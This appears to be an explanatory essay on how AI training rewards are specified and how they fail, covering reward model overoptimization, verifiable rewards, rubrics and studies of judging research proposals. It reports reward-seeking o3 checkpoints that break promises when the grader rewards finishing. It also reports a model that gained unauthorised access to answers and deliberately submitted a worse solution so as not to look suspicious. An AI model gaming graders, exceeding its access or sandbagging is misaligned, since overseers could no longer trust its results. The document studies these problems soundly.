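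Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because they found this much easier to do consistently than scoring each clip. Comparisons were also cheap, with 5,000 taking an estimated five hours or so of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the team collected them only at the start of training, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of the goal. As with the dice game in Wittgenstein's example, the person giving the instruction had no reason to rule out the behaviour until it appeared. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people object to such behaviour when they see it.

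### When a higher score means a worse answer

Developers soon applied the method to language models. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for people's judgement, and training favours answers that score well whether or not people would like them.

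Measuring the damage with real annotators would take a very large number of comparisons, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called them "gold" scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then selected answers that a small model scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked how the gold score changed.

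The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the language model's usual ones by

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

and found that the average gold score follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

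| Answers to choose from | d | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Picking the best of 22,000 answers would do no better than picking the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, though with a different formula.

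Random error in the reward model would not be enough to cause the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point above average in true quality. Half the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring answers, for example because optimisation has found a kind of answer that the comparisons never covered.

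More comparisons and larger reward models both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Engineers often add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. In these experiments the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though the team warns that this may depend on the settings.

The study's main weakness is that its "truth" was itself a model, whose judgments were always consistent and whose design was similar to that of the models learning from it. People are less consistent, so quality could start to fall at a quite different point when they make the comparisons. The general pattern has held up, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It also notes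 that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the number of comparisons affects the result.

### Models that aim at the grader

A capable model may also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

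The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy trained on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other trained on documents that reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

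| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. This gap is more informative than any single figure in the table, because the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent for all the copies. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same version did before training on any documents.

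The team found a similar trend for harmless matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. None of these versions had been through safety training, so the experiments do not show how the released o3 would behave.

Reward-seeking is harder to correct than an ordinary shortcut, which more varied examples can often rule out. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets full marks in every new setting, so training on more varied examples doesn't penalise it. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. Their forecast is consistent with the trend they measured within one run.

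### Rewards from an automatic check

One way to avoid the errors of a learned judge is to use tasks that a program can check. The program can compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on software the model wrote. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward.

A common form of training has the model attempt the same problem several times. If attempt i has the reward rᵢ, and r̄ is the average reward for that problem, each weight changes by

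w ← w + η(rᵢ − r̄) ∂ ln πᵢ/∂w,

where πᵢ is the probability that the model gave to that attempt and η sets the size of the step. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the factor is 0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

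This method can teach skills that people cannot explain, because nobody has to write out the steps of a solution. But it needs an exact test of success, as AlphaGo did.

In November 2025 Karpathy returned to his "Software 2.0" essay in a comment that Willison (2025) quotes. He now thought the best predictor of whether a neural network will do a task well is verifiability, meaning how far an AI "can 'practice' something". To practice a task, the program must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one.

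The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a similar claim. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve and seconds to check. Other tasks are the reverse, since anyone can invent a diet in a moment but testing it would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable it is, which depends on five conditions:

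- **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed.** Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale.** Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise.** The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward.** It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a good set of tests. By this account, a picture's label is an answer key for one question.

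The claim fits much of the recent progress. Research automation has concentrated on fields with clear measures, such as mathematics and software, and in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. However, Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, and he also says that benchmarks which are hard to check struggle to become popular. Solved benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about tasks that nobody could turn into a benchmark. Wei also measures nothing precisely enough to justify the word "proportional".

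The first condition excludes any task whose rule is unsettled. It is easy to overestimate how well a task meets the fourth. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, but seeing pictures load does not show whether strangers can read private messages.

### Checks that are too loose or too strict

An automatic check usually specifies only part of the task, so it can pass bad work. For example, a sorting test that checks only whether the output is in order would pass a program that returns an empty list. A check can also reject good work. If a user asks for an error message when a file is missing, and the test looks for the exact words "File not found", a program that reports "No such file" fails even though it does what the user asked.

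Strict tests of this sort damaged one of the best-known measures of programming ability. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems users reported in open-source software, and runs tests to decide whether the model's change fixes them. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, so the scores are hard to interpret.

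A software project also needs more than code that passes the tests. The people who maintain it may reject a working change because it is hard to read, repeats existing code or will cause trouble later. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them into the project. Anthropic reported in November that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the company's comparison. The new standard is closer to what users of the software want. It also brings back human judgement, because nobody has fully specified what makes a change worth accepting.

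A sound check can still fail if the model sees the correct answers. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's published account of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Rubrics for tasks without a check

Many useful tasks, such as answering a medical question, have no automatic check. A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller ones. For each question, an expert or a model writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight. A model then reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

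score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the signs that call for urgent care | 3 | yes | yes |
| Takes the child's age into account | 2 | no | yes |
| Avoids medical jargon | 1 | yes | no |

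Answer A scores (3 + 1)/6 = 0.67 and answer B scores (3 + 2)/6 = 0.83. Training then uses these scores like any other reward.

*HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to test medical answers, with criteria written by 262 doctors for 5,000 conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics in training. AI companies pay specialists by the hour to write rubrics, among other things.

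Unlike a bare comparison, a rubric records why one answer is better, so if a model starts to score well for a bad reason, somebody can find the criterion responsible and change it. A model that cannot reliably judge a whole answer can also use a rubric to judge one narrow point at a time.

But a rubric is also a partial specification. Answer B could recommend a dangerous dose of medicine and still score 0.83, because no criterion mentions doses. A model could also learn to end every answer with a list of urgent symptoms, even answers about a grazed knee, if that raised the judge's score often enough. The results on reward models give good reason to expect such problems when training optimizes heavily for another model's judgments.

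The weights can also decide which answer scores higher. If avoiding jargon had a weight of 2 and the child's age a weight of 1, the two answers would swap scores. Experts who agree on every "yes" and "no" in the table may therefore still disagree about which answer is better.

### Choosing between research proposals

Experts find it hard to agree when they judge research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so there were no outcomes to check, and the paper used the researchers' judgement as the standard.

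Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. At first, two researchers' preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

The team then had researchers discuss their scores in pairs and revise them. When researchers said they were strongly confident after a discussion, their judgements matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68 per cent of the time. For the final test, the team kept only these confident, post-discussion judgements, and only when the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, since one would otherwise have been in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimates that another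 researcher would agree with their labels 77 per cent of the time.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, agreeing with 60 per cent of the labels. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and no other model clearly beat chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests of carrying out tasks autonomously.

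The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The table averages the model's results with and without access to the original question, except in the second row, where Baig and colleagues report the model's best result.

| Pairs | Number | Fable 5 | Researchers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 60% | 77% |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | 52 | 62% | about 70% |
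| Proposals that answer different questions | 74 | 65% | 76% |
| Proposals that answer the same question | 18 | 39% | 82% |

The last row suggests that a model acting as a judge can misapply a rubric that is clear enough for people. The rubric told both researchers and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. This consideration drove 42 per cent of their written justifications when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5 per cent for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

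The rubric still raised Fable 5's agreement with the labels from 46 to 60 per cent. Examples of the researchers' earlier judgements helped some models but not others. Models that saw them often relied on crude rules, such as judging by which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

### Poor judgement or an unsettled target

A low score on this test could mean that the models judge research badly, or that there is no settled answer. Suppose first that the researchers share a view of which proposal is better, but each mistakenly picks the other one with probability p. Two researchers then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). They agreed 77 per cent of the time, so 2p(1 − p) = 0.23, which gives p = 0.13. A model that knew the shared view perfectly would agree with 87 per cent of the labels, and a model that agrees with 60 per cent would be right about the shared view 64 per cent of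 the time. Accidental errors in the labels therefore explain little of Fable 5's low score.

The results for the clearest pairs agree with this calculation. Fable 5 matched the label on 64 per cent of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label, and on 56 per cent of the 16 pairs where most of those scores went against it. If disagreement among the researchers were the main obstacle, the model should have done much better where they agreed.

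The assumption of a shared view is only partly true, however. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a model to sort the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Misreading or confusing text | 23% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer its question | 5% |
| Not knowing of earlier work | 9% |
| Different expectations about how AI will behave or which techniques will work | 23% |
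| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

The first three causes are mistakes or gaps that people can fix by discussing them. Different expectations are harder to resolve, but experiments could eventually show who was right. Different weights mean that the rule itself is unsettled. They account for about a fifth of the disagreement, so it seems that most of the target could be settled, even if nobody has settled it yet.

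Models may also detect the right qualities but weigh them differently than researchers do. When the team asked models which of two proposals was more novel, the answers tracked the researchers' preferences well but had no correlation with the models' own preferences. Such a model could improve by changing how much novelty counts, without learning anything new about research.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 could not search the web. The objection has some support, because Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer. More time might also improve the researchers' labels and make the test a fairer measure of both.

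Models do far better when an experiment can show who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems from AI research, each with a measurable score. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate program wrote the code so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn defined taste as efficiency, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing has twice the taste. By this measure, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

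The August test of proposals did not include Opus 5.5, so part of the contrast may come from comparing different models. The tasks also differ in the way that the claim about verifiability would predict. Sherburn fixed the problem in advance and measured progress on it, while the choice of problem was a large part of what the ten safety researchers had to judge. Checking their answers in the same way would require someone to carry out both proposals in each pair and then decide which result mattered more.
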